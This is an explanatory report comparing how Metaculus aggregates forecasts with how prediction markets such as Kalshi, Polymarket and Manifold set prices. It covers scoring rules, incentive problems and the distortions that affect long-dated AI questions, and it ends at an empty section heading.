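# Why Metaculus is not a prediction market: forecast aggregation and trading compared

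## How Metaculus and prediction markets turn opinions into a probability

Metaculus is an online platform where people forecast events such as elections, epidemics and the arrival of artificial general intelligence. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded it in 2015. Users state how likely they think an event is, and Metaculus combines their answers into one published probability. Once the outcome is known, it scores each user for accuracy.

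Prediction markets also get a probability from a crowd, but through trading. People buy and sell shares that pay a fixed sum, typically one dollar, if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A share priced at 30 cents is a good buy only for someone who thinks the event is more than 30% likely, so observers read the price as a probability.

Metaculus says in its FAQ that it has some similarities to a prediction market, "but ultimately is not one". Traders in a market buy when they think the price implies too low a probability and sell when they think it too high. Metaculus asks its users for the probability itself and then aggregates the answers. It calls this design a "prediction aggregator", though researchers tend to say "prediction poll", and it accepts that the design has disadvantages as well as advantages. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, a short account of the platform's purpose,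 makes the same distinction, stating that Metaculus forecasters buy no shares and stake no money, unlike users of Kalshi or Polymarket.

Kalshi is a federally regulated American exchange, and Polymarket runs on a blockchain. Both take real money, and Recht (2026) reported in *No One Buys Corn in the Corn Market* that their trading volume grew fivefold in 2026. Much of the trading has little to do with the questions that interest policymakers. Sports made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Manifold lets users write their own questions and trade on them with play money.

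Metaculus differs from the other three platforms because its users report a number instead of trading. Money cannot be the dividing line. Manifold is a market because its users trade shares at a price, yet they risk no dollars, while Metaculus awards cash prizes. The Metaculus Cup for fall 2026 has a prize pool of $5,000, and Metaculus (2026) promised to add $2,500 if the crowd's forecast beat a guest forecaster, Kiko Llaneras. Some researchers do sort the platforms by money. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price in Prediction Markets*, excluded both Metaculus and Manifold from their data as systems whose prices reflect no real economic risk. That was sensible for a study of arbitrage, but Metaculus has no prices. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, rejects as false the claim that prediction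 markets depend on real stakes.

### Three ways to judge a probability

A single outcome cannot show that a 30% forecast was wrong, however the platform produced it. A platform's forecasts can be judged over many questions, and the rest of this report uses three measures to do that.

A platform is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often events happen. For example, events it gives a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, described a study that tested calibration on about one million resolved questions from all four platforms.

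*Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026) makes a good objection to judging forecasts by calibration alone. Suppose a forecaster gives every team in a league a 50% chance of winning every match. In a sport without draws, half of the teams that play win, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone predict which team will win. A second forecaster gives one team a 100% chance in each match and is wrong in 1% of matches. This forecaster is slightly less calibrated but far more useful, because the forecasts have better discrimination, meaning that they better separate events that happen from events that do not.

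The Brier score depends on both. It is the average, across questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Decker's uninformative forecaster scores 0.25 every time, and the one who misses 1% of matches averages 0.01.

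### From forecasts to the Community Prediction

A Metaculus question starts with written criteria for how it will resolve. On a yes-or-no question, the user moves a slider to a probability and submits it. Until the question closes, the user can revise that forecast, reaffirm it (which records the same number again) or withdraw it. By default, a forecast lapses after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the user updates or reaffirms it. Metaculus excludes a lapsed or withdrawn forecast from the combined figure from then on, but does not change the figures for earlier days.

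Metaculus calls the combined figure the Community Prediction. It hides this figure for a while after a question opens so that the first few forecasts do not anchor later ones. After that, forecasters see it unless they hide it in their settings, so their forecasts are not fully independent of the crowd's. The Community Prediction excludes forecasts from bots by default.

Metaculus takes the latest forecast from each person and numbers these forecasts from oldest to newest, starting at 1. Forecast number n gets a weight proportional to e^√n, where e is about 2.718. Metaculus then sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and adds up their weights in that order. The forecast at which the running total reaches half the total weight is the weighted median, which Metaculus calls the Community Prediction.

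The square root keeps the weighting from favoring recent forecasts too heavily. With 100 forecasters, the newest dozen together hold about half the total weight. The newest one holds about 5%, so a single newcomer can't move the figure much. As a rule of thumb, roughly √N new or updated forecasts will substantially shift the figure on a question with N forecasters, so a group of about ten reacting to news could do it here.

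The FAQ gives an example in which three people forecast a five-day question. Alex predicts 80% throughout. Bailey predicts 60% on the first day and withdraws at the end of the third. Cedar joins on the second day and predicts 20%. The Community Prediction is 70% on the first day, 60% on the second and third, and 50% on the last two.

Those are plain medians, without the recency weights. While all three forecasts stand, the weights don't change the result. Cedar's forecast is the newest, but it carries only about 45% of the total weight, so the median is still Bailey's 60%. After Bailey leaves, the weights would matter, because Cedar's forecast would outweigh Alex's by about three to two and a strict weighted median would be Cedar's 20%. With so few forecasters, small changes can move the result a lot.

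A median also ignores how far the extreme forecasts are from the middle. If Cedar had said 1% instead of 20%, the median of the three forecasts would still be 60%. This protects the Community Prediction from cranks and typing errors, but it also loses information when an outlying forecaster has good reason to be so sure.

Many questions ask for a date or a quantity instead of a yes or no. A Metaculus user answers these by drawing a probability curve, built from up to five overlapping bell-like shapes, and the platform combines the users' curves. A market usually has to split the same question into several yes-or-no shares, one for each range of outcomes.

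### From trades to a price

Gebele and Matthes describe the arithmetic the markets share. A YES share pays 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, and a NO share pays the reverse. Holding one of each guarantees a payout of 1, so the two prices should add up to 1, apart from fees and other trading costs. If they added up to 0.95, anyone could buy both shares and keep the 0.05 difference.

The same pressure ties related questions together. Where exactly one of several candidates must win, the YES prices for all of them should sum to about 1, because a trader who can buy the full set for less has a sure profit. No such force acts on a Metaculus question group, a page of related questions on which each has its own Community Prediction. Those figures can add up to more or less than 100% even when only one outcome is possible. (Metaculus has a separate multiple-choice format that does force the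 total to 100%.)

Kalshi and Polymarket match buyers with sellers through an order book, a public list of offers. Suppose the highest offer to buy YES is 60 cents, and sellers offer 100 shares at 62 cents and another 200 at 64. The midpoint between the best buy and sell offers, 61 cents, serves as the probability. If a trader then buys 250 shares, the first 100 cost 62 cents each and the other 150 cost 64 cents each. The lowest sell offer is now 64 cents, so the midpoint rises to 62. The trader raised the probability by buying all the cheaper shares, without entering a forecast.

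An order book needs people on both sides, and a small question may attract hardly any. Manifold therefore relies on an automated market maker, a program that always stands ready to trade at a price set by formula. One common design, the constant-product market maker, keeps a pool of YES and NO shares and holds the product of the two quantities fixed. The price of YES is the NO shares' fraction of the pool. Start with 100 of each, so that the price is 50%, and let a trader spend 50 units of play money on YES:

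- The program turns the 50 units into 50 YES and 50 NO shares and adds them to the pool, which now holds 150 of each.
- It pays out YES shares until the product is back at 10,000. That leaves 66.7 YES in the pool and gives the trader 83.3.
- The price of YES is now 150 divided by 216.7, or 69%. The trader paid 60% per share on average, because the price climbed during the purchase.

If the pool had started with 1,000 of each, the same 50 units would have moved the price only to 52%. A trade's effect on the price therefore depends on the depth of the pool as well as the size of the trade, and a newcomer who overlooks this can move the price sharply in a thin market. One commenter on *predictive performance on metaculus vs manifold markets*, a comparison posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributed most of Manifold's narrow price spikes to this mistake and added that other traders quickly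 correct them.

According to Entropic Thoughts' *First Impressions of Metaculus*, a single trader in a deep market usually lacks the money to push the price all the way to their own estimate, and would be unwise to stake everything even if they had enough. A trade therefore mostly shows whether the trader thinks the price is too high or too low. Someone who thinks the price is right has no reason to trade, whereas on Metaculus their forecast counts toward the median like any other.

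An event also doesn't always have a single market price. Gebele and Matthes matched contracts on the same event across real-money platforms and found that prices were typically 2–4% away from where they should have been after trading costs, even in the busiest markets. A trader could in principle close such a gap, but would have to tie up money on both platforms until the event is settled. Some contracts that appear to match are also different bets. For the day's highest temperature in New York, Kalshi used a weather station in Central Park and Polymarket used one at LaGuardia Airport.

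### The same three people in a market

If Alex, Bailey and Cedar traded instead of reporting their forecasts, the resulting probability would depend on how much money each has and how boldly each bets. To calculate it, we need an assumption, and a convenient one is that each bets to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. Gamblers and investors call this the Kelly criterion. Under this rule, people stake more the further the price is from their own belief, and they never risk everything unless they are certain.

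*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows how a market of Kelly bettors combines their beliefs into a price. Suppose a trader believes the probability is p and the price is m. If p is above m, the trader spends a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of their wealth on YES. If p is below m, they spend a fraction (m − p)/m on NO. The price at which the two sides balance is the average of all the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth.

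If Alex and Bailey have 100 dollars each and Cedar has 800, the price is (100 × 80% + 100 × 60% + 800 × 20%) / 1,000, or 30%.

| | Belief | Wealth before | Stake at a price of 30% | Wealth if it happens | Wealth if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | 80% | $100 | $71 on YES | $267 | $29 |
| Bailey | 60% | $100 | $43 on YES | $200 | $57 |
| Cedar | 20% | $800 | $267 on NO | $533 | $914 |

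The same three opinions produce a Community Prediction of 60% and a market price of 30%. Most of that gap comes from Cedar's money. With equal wealth, the price would be the simple average of the opinions, 53%. The remaining gap, from 53% to 60%, is the difference between the average and the median.

Suppose the event happens. Alex's wealth is multiplied by the ratio of Alex's belief to the price, 80/30, and Cedar's by 20/30. If an identical question came up and all three held the same beliefs, the price would open at 44% instead of 30%. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock show that this shift in wealth follows Bayes' law, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Each person's share of the money serves as the prior probability that this person is the one to believe, and the payouts update it.

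According to *Combinatorial Modelling and Learning with Prediction Markets* (2012), when all traders have logarithmic preferences, the best of them ends up setting the price over many questions, so the market does as well as its best trader. The paper treats logarithmic preferences as a special case, though, and real traders need not fit it. They bet too much or too little, change their minds when they see the price, and bring in money from outside. Cedar's 800 dollars could come from years of good forecasts or from an inheritance, and the price would be 30% either way.

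The Community Prediction has no equivalent of this learning. It gives recent forecasts more weight but otherwise treats all forecasters equally. As *predictive performance on metaculus vs manifold markets* also notes, this differs from Manifold. If Alex has been right fifty times running and Cedar wrong fifty times, their next forecasts count equally. Metaculus does keep track records, but it uses them for scores, rankings and prizes.

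For years Metaculus also ran a model, the Metaculus Prediction, that adjusted and weighted each user's forecasts to try to beat even the best individuals. On questions that resolved in 2021, it had a Brier score of 0.107, against 0.108 for the Community Prediction. A calculation in the discussion of *exploring metaculus community predictions*, which covered all questions and the whole time each was open, put the scores at 0.122 and 0.127 respectively. The gap could be larger within particular categories, including artificial intelligence. Metaculus retired the model in November 2024. Researchers have had better results with skill weighting in experiments, but on Metaculus's own questions the model was only slightly more accurate overall than the simple median.

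## What each system rewards, and the errors that follow

Metaculus and prediction markets both reward people for knowing more than others. But each also rewards habits that have little to do with knowledge, and these habits cause errors in the published probability.

### Why the log score rewards honesty

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses a die to show how a careless scoring formula can reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the outcome that happened, and the question is whether a fair die will land on six. A forecaster who reports the true chance, 17%, averages 0.72 points. One who reports 5% averages 0.80, because the die usually lands on something else.

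Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect their best score when they report exactly what they believe. The log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is one such rule. On the die question, an honest forecast of 17% averages −0.45, while 5% averages −0.54 and 30% averages −0.50.

Whatever probability a forecaster believes, reporting it gives the highest expected log score. Someone who believes the probability is t and reports r expects a score of t × ln r + (1 − t) × ln(1 − r). As r increases, the first term rises at a rate of t/r and the second falls at a rate of (1 − t)/(1 − r). These rates are equal only when r = t, and the expected score increases as r moves toward t from either side.

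The Brier score is also proper. Metaculus prefers the log score because it is more sensitive to forecasts below 10% and above 90%, and Metaculus aims to forecast rare events with large consequences. The log score heavily penalizes confident forecasts that turn out wrong. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and lowers it by 2.3 if the forecaster is wrong.

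### Baseline and Peer scores

Metaculus turns the log score into two others. If p is the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question, then at any moment:

- Baseline score = 100 × (log₂ p + 1)
- Peer score = 100 × (ln p − the average of the other forecasters' ln p)

The Baseline score compares a forecaster with chance. A forecast of 50% scores 0, and certainty in the right answer would score 100. A forecast of 80% scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it does not, so someone who believes 80% has an expected score of +28. Reporting 90% instead would lower that expected score to +21, and reporting 99% would lower it to −34.

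The Peer score compares forecasters with each other. If Alex, Bailey and Cedar again forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the event happens, their Peer scores are +83.7, +40.5 and −124.2. If it does not happen, their scores are −104, 0 and +104. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, because any points Alex gains by beating Cedar are points Cedar loses.

Metaculus averages both scores over the whole period from the question's opening to its scheduled close, and a forecaster scores zero for any time without a standing forecast. If the event happens early, everyone also scores zero for the remaining time. Without this rule the score would not be proper, though the rule looks unfair to people who were right. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, showed the problem on Good Judgment Open, a forecasting platform that lacked such a rule. Suppose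 an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves as No after a year. Those two weeks make up the whole scoring period if the event happens, but only 2 weeks out of 52 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believed 10% would therefore get the best expected score by reporting 74%.

### What a trader earns

The economist Robin Hanson designed a market with a built-in scoring rule, which makes the two kinds of reward easy to compare. In this market, described in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007), anyone may replace the current probability with their own and receive the new number's score minus the old number's score. With the log score, a trader who moves the price from q to p earns b × ln(p/q) if the event happens and b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it does not. The market's sponsor chooses the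 constant b and covers any shortfall. According to *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010), the sponsor can lose at most b × ln N on a question with N outcomes that start out equally likely.

Suppose b is 100, the price starts at 50%, and each of our three people moves it to their own belief. The event then happens.

| | Forecast | Peer score | Market payoff if Cedar trades first, then Bailey, then Alex | Market payoff if Alex trades first, then Bailey, then Cedar |
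|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | 80% | +83.7 | +28.8 | +47.0 |
| Bailey | 60% | +40.5 | +109.9 | −28.8 |
| Cedar | 20% | −124.2 | −91.6 | −109.9 |
| Total | | 0 | +47.0 | −91.6 |

A trader in the market profits by improving on the last price, while a forecaster on Metaculus earns Peer points by being more accurate than the other forecasters. Bailey's opinion is the same in every column, and on Metaculus it earns 40.5 points whatever order the forecasters arrive in. In the market, Bailey does best by arriving just after Cedar has pushed the price down to 20%, and loses money by arriving after Alex, because moving the price from 80% to 60% makes it less accurate.

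Kalshi and Polymarket use order books instead of Hanson's rule, but traders on them still profit only by buying at a price that was too low or selling at one that was too high. Traders also choose how much to risk, so the same person can buy a thousand shares after studying a question for a week and five on a hunch. A Metaculus forecaster can't stake more on the question they have researched better. A reader raised this when Metaculus announced its current scores, and Metaculus replied that the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting research programme, had let people state their confidence and later abandoned the idea.

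### Effort, copying and updating

A proper scoring rule gives people a reason to report what they believe, but it doesn't necessarily give them a reason to research the question. Scott Alexander described a 2021 dispute about this on Astral Codex Ten. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote a weekly coronavirus roundup, had considered quoting Metaculus but disliked its scoring. Ross Rheingans-Yoo explained that on many questions at the time, users gained points even if they were as wrong as possible. Someone who spent one second on each of a thousand questions would outscore someone who spent an hour on a single question. The same approach would have lost a lot of money on PredictIt, a real-money market.

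Metaculus co-founder Anthony Aguirre answered that the platform needs many forecasts and that a small reward for taking part attracts them. He said users still earned far more for being right, and that anyone who wanted easy points would do best to copy the existing crowd forecast, which would leave it unchanged. Alexander found this somewhat reassuring but still felt less inclined to take part.

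Copying does some harm, though. Sempere and Lawsen argue that people who copy the crowd on many questions rarely come back to update, so their old forecasts slow the crowd's response to news. The recency weights and the lapsing of old forecasts should now limit this. Copying can also take prize money from people who worked out their own forecasts. Metaculus (2022) calculated that a simple bot copying the crowd's median would have finished first in its Trade Signal Tournament and won about 15% of the prize money. Ten such bots would almost certainly have taken most of it.

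Metaculus responded by hiding the crowd's median forecast at the start of tournament questions. It analyzed two tournaments and found that hiding the median for the first 20% to 30% of each question's duration would have put even a more sophisticated bot, which entered 50% until it could see the median, in the bottom half of the ranking.

In November 2023, Metaculus replaced its old points with the Baseline and Peer scores. Neither score guarantees a gain to someone who is badly wrong, which dealt with the first complaint. The change partly dealt with the second, that the old points rewarded quantity over quality. One leaderboard now ranks people by their average Peer score, so a person can do well with a few carefully researched questions. Metaculus found that a plain average put lucky people with fewer than five questions at the top, so it adds zeros to any record shorter than 40 questions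 to bring it up to 40. The Baseline leaderboard still adds up scores, so it still favors people who forecast on more questions.

The scoring also still rewards copying. Metaculus conceded in 2023 that a user who always copied the Community Prediction would get a high Baseline ranking. The same is true of Peer scores, because the median is usually better than most of the forecasts that go into it. A fourth person who knew nothing about the question but copied the 60% median of Alex, Bailey and Cedar would have scored +27 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

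The 2023 change also kept the reward for frequent updating. Suppose someone does excellent research on the first day of a 100-day question, beats the other forecasters by 40 points and never returns. By default the forecast lapses after ten days, so the final Peer score is only about +4. A trader who did the same research could buy shares on the first day, hold them and collect the full profit. Metaculus acknowledged this advantage of markets when it explained the change, and suggested scoring only the forecast that stands when the hidden period ends. Its FAQ now describes such a "spot" score, which would also deal with copying, but the standard scores still average over time. Averaging encourages forecasters to keep their forecasts up to date, which is what readers want.

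### Thin markets and fees

Copying the price in a market earns nothing, but people with information to add may not trade either. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, describes a case in which one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows they are uninformed. Nobody will bet against the informed person, so the price never reflects the information. A scoring rule would easily get it from that person. Hanson adds that scoring rules are weaker when many people answer, because somebody has to choose a formula for combining the answers.

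Hanson also points out that in an unsubsidised market one trader's gain is another's loss. Perfectly rational people who only want to make money should therefore refuse to bet with one another, since an offer to trade suggests that the other side knows more. Real markets need some people who trade for other reasons, such as overconfidence, entertainment or hedging. An importer who would lose money from a new tariff might pay 35 cents for a share while believing the tariff only 30% likely, because the payout would arrive when the firm needed it. Such trades let informed traders profit, but also push the price away from what traders actually believe until the informed traders act.

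Many markets are small. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) covers 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025. The median contract attracted $8,982 in total, even with contracts under $1,000 excluded. In Asterisk (2026), a former chief technology officer of Metaculus who now runs an AI forecasting company describes Kalshi's early markets on COVID-19, which averaged about $8,000 each. One of them gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed 35,000 in the last week of December 2021, a week before the Omicron variant hit. Cases did exceed that number. A single miss doesn't prove much, but a price backed by so little money deserves less trust than its precision suggests.

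Fees leave small pricing errors in place even where trading is heavy. In the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi charged a trader who accepted an existing offer 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars per share, where P is the price in dollars. The fee at 50 cents was 1.75 cents, so a trader who thought the true probability was 51% would have expected to lose money by buying at that price.

### Overpriced long shots and extreme forecasts

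Gamblers have long tended to pay too much for unlikely outcomes, and Bürgi and colleagues found the same on Kalshi. Buyers of shares under 10 cents lost over 60% of their money on average, while buyers of shares above 50 cents made a small profit. If buyers of 5-cent shares lose 60% on average, the events happen only about 2% of the time. Their model can reproduce the pattern if traders disagree moderately and slightly overestimate small probabilities.

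The evidence from Polymarket is less clear. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar overall, though the margin of error included zero. Weighting each contract equally reduced the loss to 6.3 cents. Grouping related contracts into events, such as all the candidates in one election, and weighting each event equally produced a gain of 4.1 cents. Returns were worst in events with many contracts and in those that drew the most long-shot money. The bias was robust in politics and cryptocurrency and absent in sports. These results are a reason to be wary of a 4-cent price, especially in a popular political market, but they don't justify correcting every low price by the same amount.

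Metaculus also has trouble with unlikely events, because neither system offers much reward for correcting their probabilities. Suppose everyone says 3% and the true probability is 0.3%. A forecaster who reports 0.3% will probably gain 2.7 Peer points, which is tiny compared with the 84 that Alex earned. A trader who buys NO at 97 cents will probably make just under 3% after the Kalshi fee. The trader can repeat the purchase many times, but needs $97 for every $3 of profit and has to wait for the money.

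Prizes can distort Metaculus forecasts in the other direction. If only the top few people win, a forecaster may do better by predicting an unlikely outcome, since everyone else will also have predicted the likely one. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament with five questions in which a perfect forecaster competed against 30 others for a place in the top three. This forecaster placed 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly, not much more than the 10% expected from luck alone, and 17.3% of the time when misreporting on two questions. The gain from misreporting on any one question was much smaller in tournaments with about ten or more questions.

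Since March 2024 Metaculus has divided prize money in proportion to the square of each person's total Peer score, so there is no longer a cut-off at third place. Squaring still favors risk-taking a little. A forecaster with an even chance of 0 or 200 points expects twice the prize of one who is sure of 100. Metaculus considers the scheme "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. This is consistent with the simulation, but it is unclear whether the scheme is close to proper in small tournaments.

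### Secrets, manipulation and inside information

Competition also gives forecasters a reason to keep what they know to themselves. Sempere and Lawsen found that eight of the ten highest-ranked Metaculus users had commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they forecast. One top-ten forecaster admitted to commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with prizes. Traders have the same reason to hide their arguments, but they can't profit from what they know without moving the price at least a little.

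Sempere and Lawsen also describe a way to cheat when a score depends on other people's forecasts, though they don't claim to have observed it. If Alex set up ten fake accounts that all forecast 1%, and the event then happened, Alex's Peer score would rise from +84 to +379. The fake forecasts would also ruin the Community Prediction, at least on a question with few forecasters.

The rewards for deception are larger in markets. In 2017 an unknown outfit called Delphi Analytica released a poll showing the musician Kid Rock ahead of Debbie Stabenow, a sitting US senator. On PredictIt, the price of a share in Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before ending the day at 70. Delphi Analytica denied that it existed to move markets, but anyone who knew the poll was coming could have profited.

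A rich trader can also move the price by buying. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated an election market containing one large trader with a mistaken belief. The price moved in proportion to that trader's share of the money and the size of the mistake, then recovered as others traded against it. Recovery took longer when the other traders learned slowly or used the price as a guide. The paper's real-world example is a French trader who bet $45 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket in 2024 and temporarily raised the odds. Trump won, and the bet need not have been manipulation, since someone who sincerely thought the price too low would have done the same.

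Inside information is a more awkward case, because the insider is usually right. According to Asterisk, which treats the case as insider trading, OpenAI fired an employee in 2026 for trading on prediction markets. Polymarket and Kalshi run dozens of markets on AI, many of them about which company will have the best model on a certain date. Employees of those companies may know about a release before anyone else does, which could tempt them to trade.

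The usual defence of insider trading is that it makes the price more accurate. An insider who pays 40 cents for a contract that is nearly certain to pay a dollar pushes the price toward the truth, which benefits everyone who reads it. Some indirect evidence for this comes from a 2026 study by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, cited by Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe. It identified a small group of consistently skilled Polymarket traders whose trades were associated with more accurate prices later, though skilled traders need not be insiders. If ordinary traders expect to face insiders, they may stay away, which makes the market thinner even when no insider has anything to reveal.

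An insider on Metaculus could enter 99% and earn some points, but would have little else to gain. Among a hundred forecasters, that forecast would barely move the median, so the aggregate would reflect little of what the insider knows.

### Which questions attract the effort

Traders in an unsubsidised market profit from each other's mistakes, so skilled traders go where many others are trading. Most people trade for fun. Sports dominate Kalshi, and sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections together make up over 80% of Polymarket's volume, according to Asterisk. In Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data, which run from late 2022 to March 2026, technology accounted for 1.1% of the money spent on Polymarket, or about $260 million.

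The Asterisk analysis started with about 194,000 markets on the two exchanges and kept 6,797 that might be useful to someone other than a bettor. The AI markets did poorly by this standard. For example, Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI model cover too short a period to help anyone choose a supplier or write a law. They also depend on Arena, a site where users vote for the answers they prefer.

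Metaculus says it wants to reward accurate judgement on "important real-world events", and its scores do not depend on how much money a topic attracts. A forecaster can earn as many Peer points on a question about vaccines as on one about football. Popularity still matters somewhat, because Metaculus awards medals to question writers based on how many forecasters their questions attract. The Asterisk author, who has worked at Metaculus, concludes that it has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts on risks, health and technology but has had minimal effect on institutions.

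Someone who wants an answer to a dull but important question can pay for it under either system. On Metaculus, they can fund a tournament. In a market that uses Hanson's rule, they can choose a large b, which raises the payment for every improvement in the price. *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a LessWrong post, argues that b should measure how important the question is. It also explains that few people volunteer to pay because everybody can then read the information for free.

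## AI questions that take years to settle

Many AI questions that matter most to policymakers will take years to resolve. These questions are particularly hard for a market, because traders pay for shares now and collect only when the question resolves.

### Why waiting distorts a price

Suppose a contract pays a dollar if an AI system reaches some milestone within five years, and a trader correctly believes the chance is 10%. The trader could instead put the price of the contract in a savings account at 4% a year, where it would grow by 22% over the same period, so a dollar in five years is worth only 1/1.04⁵ dollars, or 82 cents, today.

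To a trader who believes YES has a 10% chance and values a dollar paid at resolution at 82 cents today, a YES share is worth 8.2 cents and a NO share about 74 cents. Because the two shares together cost a dollar, NO costs less than 74 cents only when YES costs more than 26 cents. At any YES price between 8.2 and 26 cents, the trader has no profitable trade, even without fees.

Most of this band lies above 10 cents because betting against an unlikely event ties up more money than betting on it. When YES is overpriced at 20 cents, a trader correcting it must pay 80 cents for each NO share and wait five years to gain 20 cents. For likely events, YES shares tie up more money. Zero Expectation's newsletter article *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* concludes that waiting biases prices upward when they are below 50% and downward when they are above it.

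The table gives the band for several probabilities on a five-year contract. The last column applies if the platform pays 3.5% a year on the value of open positions and the price stays the same until the end.

| True chance | YES prices with no profitable trade | The same, with 3.5% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 to 18.6 cents | 1.0 to 3.6 cents |
| 10% | 8.2 to 26.0 cents | 9.7 to 12.4 cents |
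| 50% | 41.1 to 58.9 cents | 48.7 to 51.3 cents |
| 90% | 74.0 to 91.8 cents | 87.6 to 90.3 cents |

Readers cannot undo the distortion by multiplying the price by some factor. The band shows only where well-informed traders would stop correcting an error. Other traders, including people who trade for fun, determine where the price ends up within the band.

Traders don't have to hold their shares until the contract resolves. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a contract on whether the world will warm by two degrees between 2021 and 2121. Someone buys YES at 50 cents, ten years of rapid warming push the price to 80, and the buyer sells at a profit 90 years early. This works only if information arrives gradually, so it would work badly for the 2100 presidential election, where most of the useful news will come in 2099. AI contracts are closer to the climate case, because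 new models and test results come out all the time. But the second buyer also has to wait and will pay less for that reason, so resale only partly solves the problem.

### Interest, holding rewards and loans

A platform can compensate traders for waiting by paying interest. As of 4 December 2026, Kalshi pays 3.50% a year on cash and open positions. Only users in the United States with an average monthly balance of at least $250 are eligible. Kalshi can change the rate at any time, and it paid 4.05% when it launched the scheme, so nobody can be sure how much interest a five-year position will earn.

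With Kalshi paying 3.5% interest, a trader whose alternative is a savings account at 4% sees the range of prices with no profitable trade on a 10% event shrink to between 9.7 and 12.4 cents. If Kalshi paid 4%, that range would disappear. A trader who expects 8% a year from the stock market would still have no profitable trade between about 8 and 29 cents, even with Kalshi's interest.

Polymarket pays a "holding reward" of 4% a year, which it says is meant to keep long-term prices accurate. As of March 2026, its terms listed 13 events covered by the reward, none of them about AI. They included the 2028 presidential election, the 2026 midterms, a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine, and whether certain national leaders would leave office.

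In September 2026 Kalshi also asked its regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, to allow trading on margin, where traders put up only part of the money they could lose. Tupikova (2026), in *Kalshi Asks the CFTC to Let Institutions Trade Event Contracts on Margin*, reported that the plan covers a few large traders and some contracts. It excludes sports, culture and "mentions", which are bets on whether someone will say a particular word. Hoffman (2026), in *Kalshi to allow trading on borrowed funds*, wrote that the remaining categories are the ones most attractive to institutions, such as elections and commodity prices. Margin would help most with NO shares on unlikely events, which cost close to a dollar each. The benefit would depend on the interest traders paid on the borrowed money.

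To offset the delay before a market resolves, Manifold mainly lends users mana, its play money. Under the system that Zero Expectation describes, Manifold lends users 1% of the mana still tied up in a bet each day, and they repay the total when the market resolves. Zero Expectation objects that loans only change the timing of payments. In its example, someone who values mana 1% less for each day of delay makes a fair 100-mana bet on a coin flip that resolves in a week. The bet is worth −6.8 mana to them without loans, −6.6 with loans, and −0.07 if Manifold instead pays 1% interest a day.

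That example understates how useful loans are on long questions. At 1% a day, loans return half the stake within ten weeks. For someone who could otherwise earn 4% on savings, waiting five years would then cost about 1% of the stake instead of 18%.

The limits on borrowing are a bigger problem. Manifold's January post *New financial system* (2026) capped a user's total loans at 100% of their net worth and loans on any one market at 5%. It also offered margin loans at 0.03% a day, or about 11% a year. One user who had reached the cap complained of having no mana to invest in a three-year market with a return above 5%. Another noted that a cap on total loans pushes people toward short-term markets, where they profit sooner.

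Manifold briefly paid 5% annual interest as well. It stopped partly because users were creating fake markets to collect it.

### Were Manifold's early prices too high?

*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a LessWrong post, compared prices on Manifold's resolved yes-or-no markets with the outcomes. On average, prices were about 8 percentage points too high three days after a market opened, about 6 points too high halfway through, and about 1 point too high three days before resolution.

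The cost of waiting could explain some of this, since it pushes low prices up and only about 36% of the markets resolved YES. But it should also push prices above 50% down, and the post found that early prices were too high across the whole range, so something else must have contributed.

One possible cause is a group of 6,082 markets about New Year's resolutions for 2024. People kept only 16% of these resolutions. Forecasting 16% for every one would have been more accurate than the early prices. The author suspected that this group accounted for much of the error.

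Some of the error may also have come from the choice of markets, because the post left out those that lasted less than a week. A market on whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve YES as soon as it happens, but usually can't resolve NO until the deadline. Dropping short markets therefore probably removed more YES results than NO results, which would make the remaining prices look too high. A commenter raised the general problem that the post had selected markets using information nobody had when the prices were set. The author agreed and decided to return the post to draft. The 8-point figure is therefore weak evidence that waiting distorts prices.

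The same data show roughly how accurate early prices on AI questions are. The post scored each topic against a constant forecast equal to the share of its markets that resolved YES, so 0 means no better than that forecast and 1 means perfect. The 4,215 AI markets scored 0.17 three days after opening, 0.31 at the midpoint and 0.64 three days before the end. Markets on US politics started higher, at 0.25. Across all topics, new markets that would take a year to resolve scored close to 0. These scores have the same selection problem, but they suggest that prices in new long-dated markets deserve little trust.

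### Long questions on Metaculus

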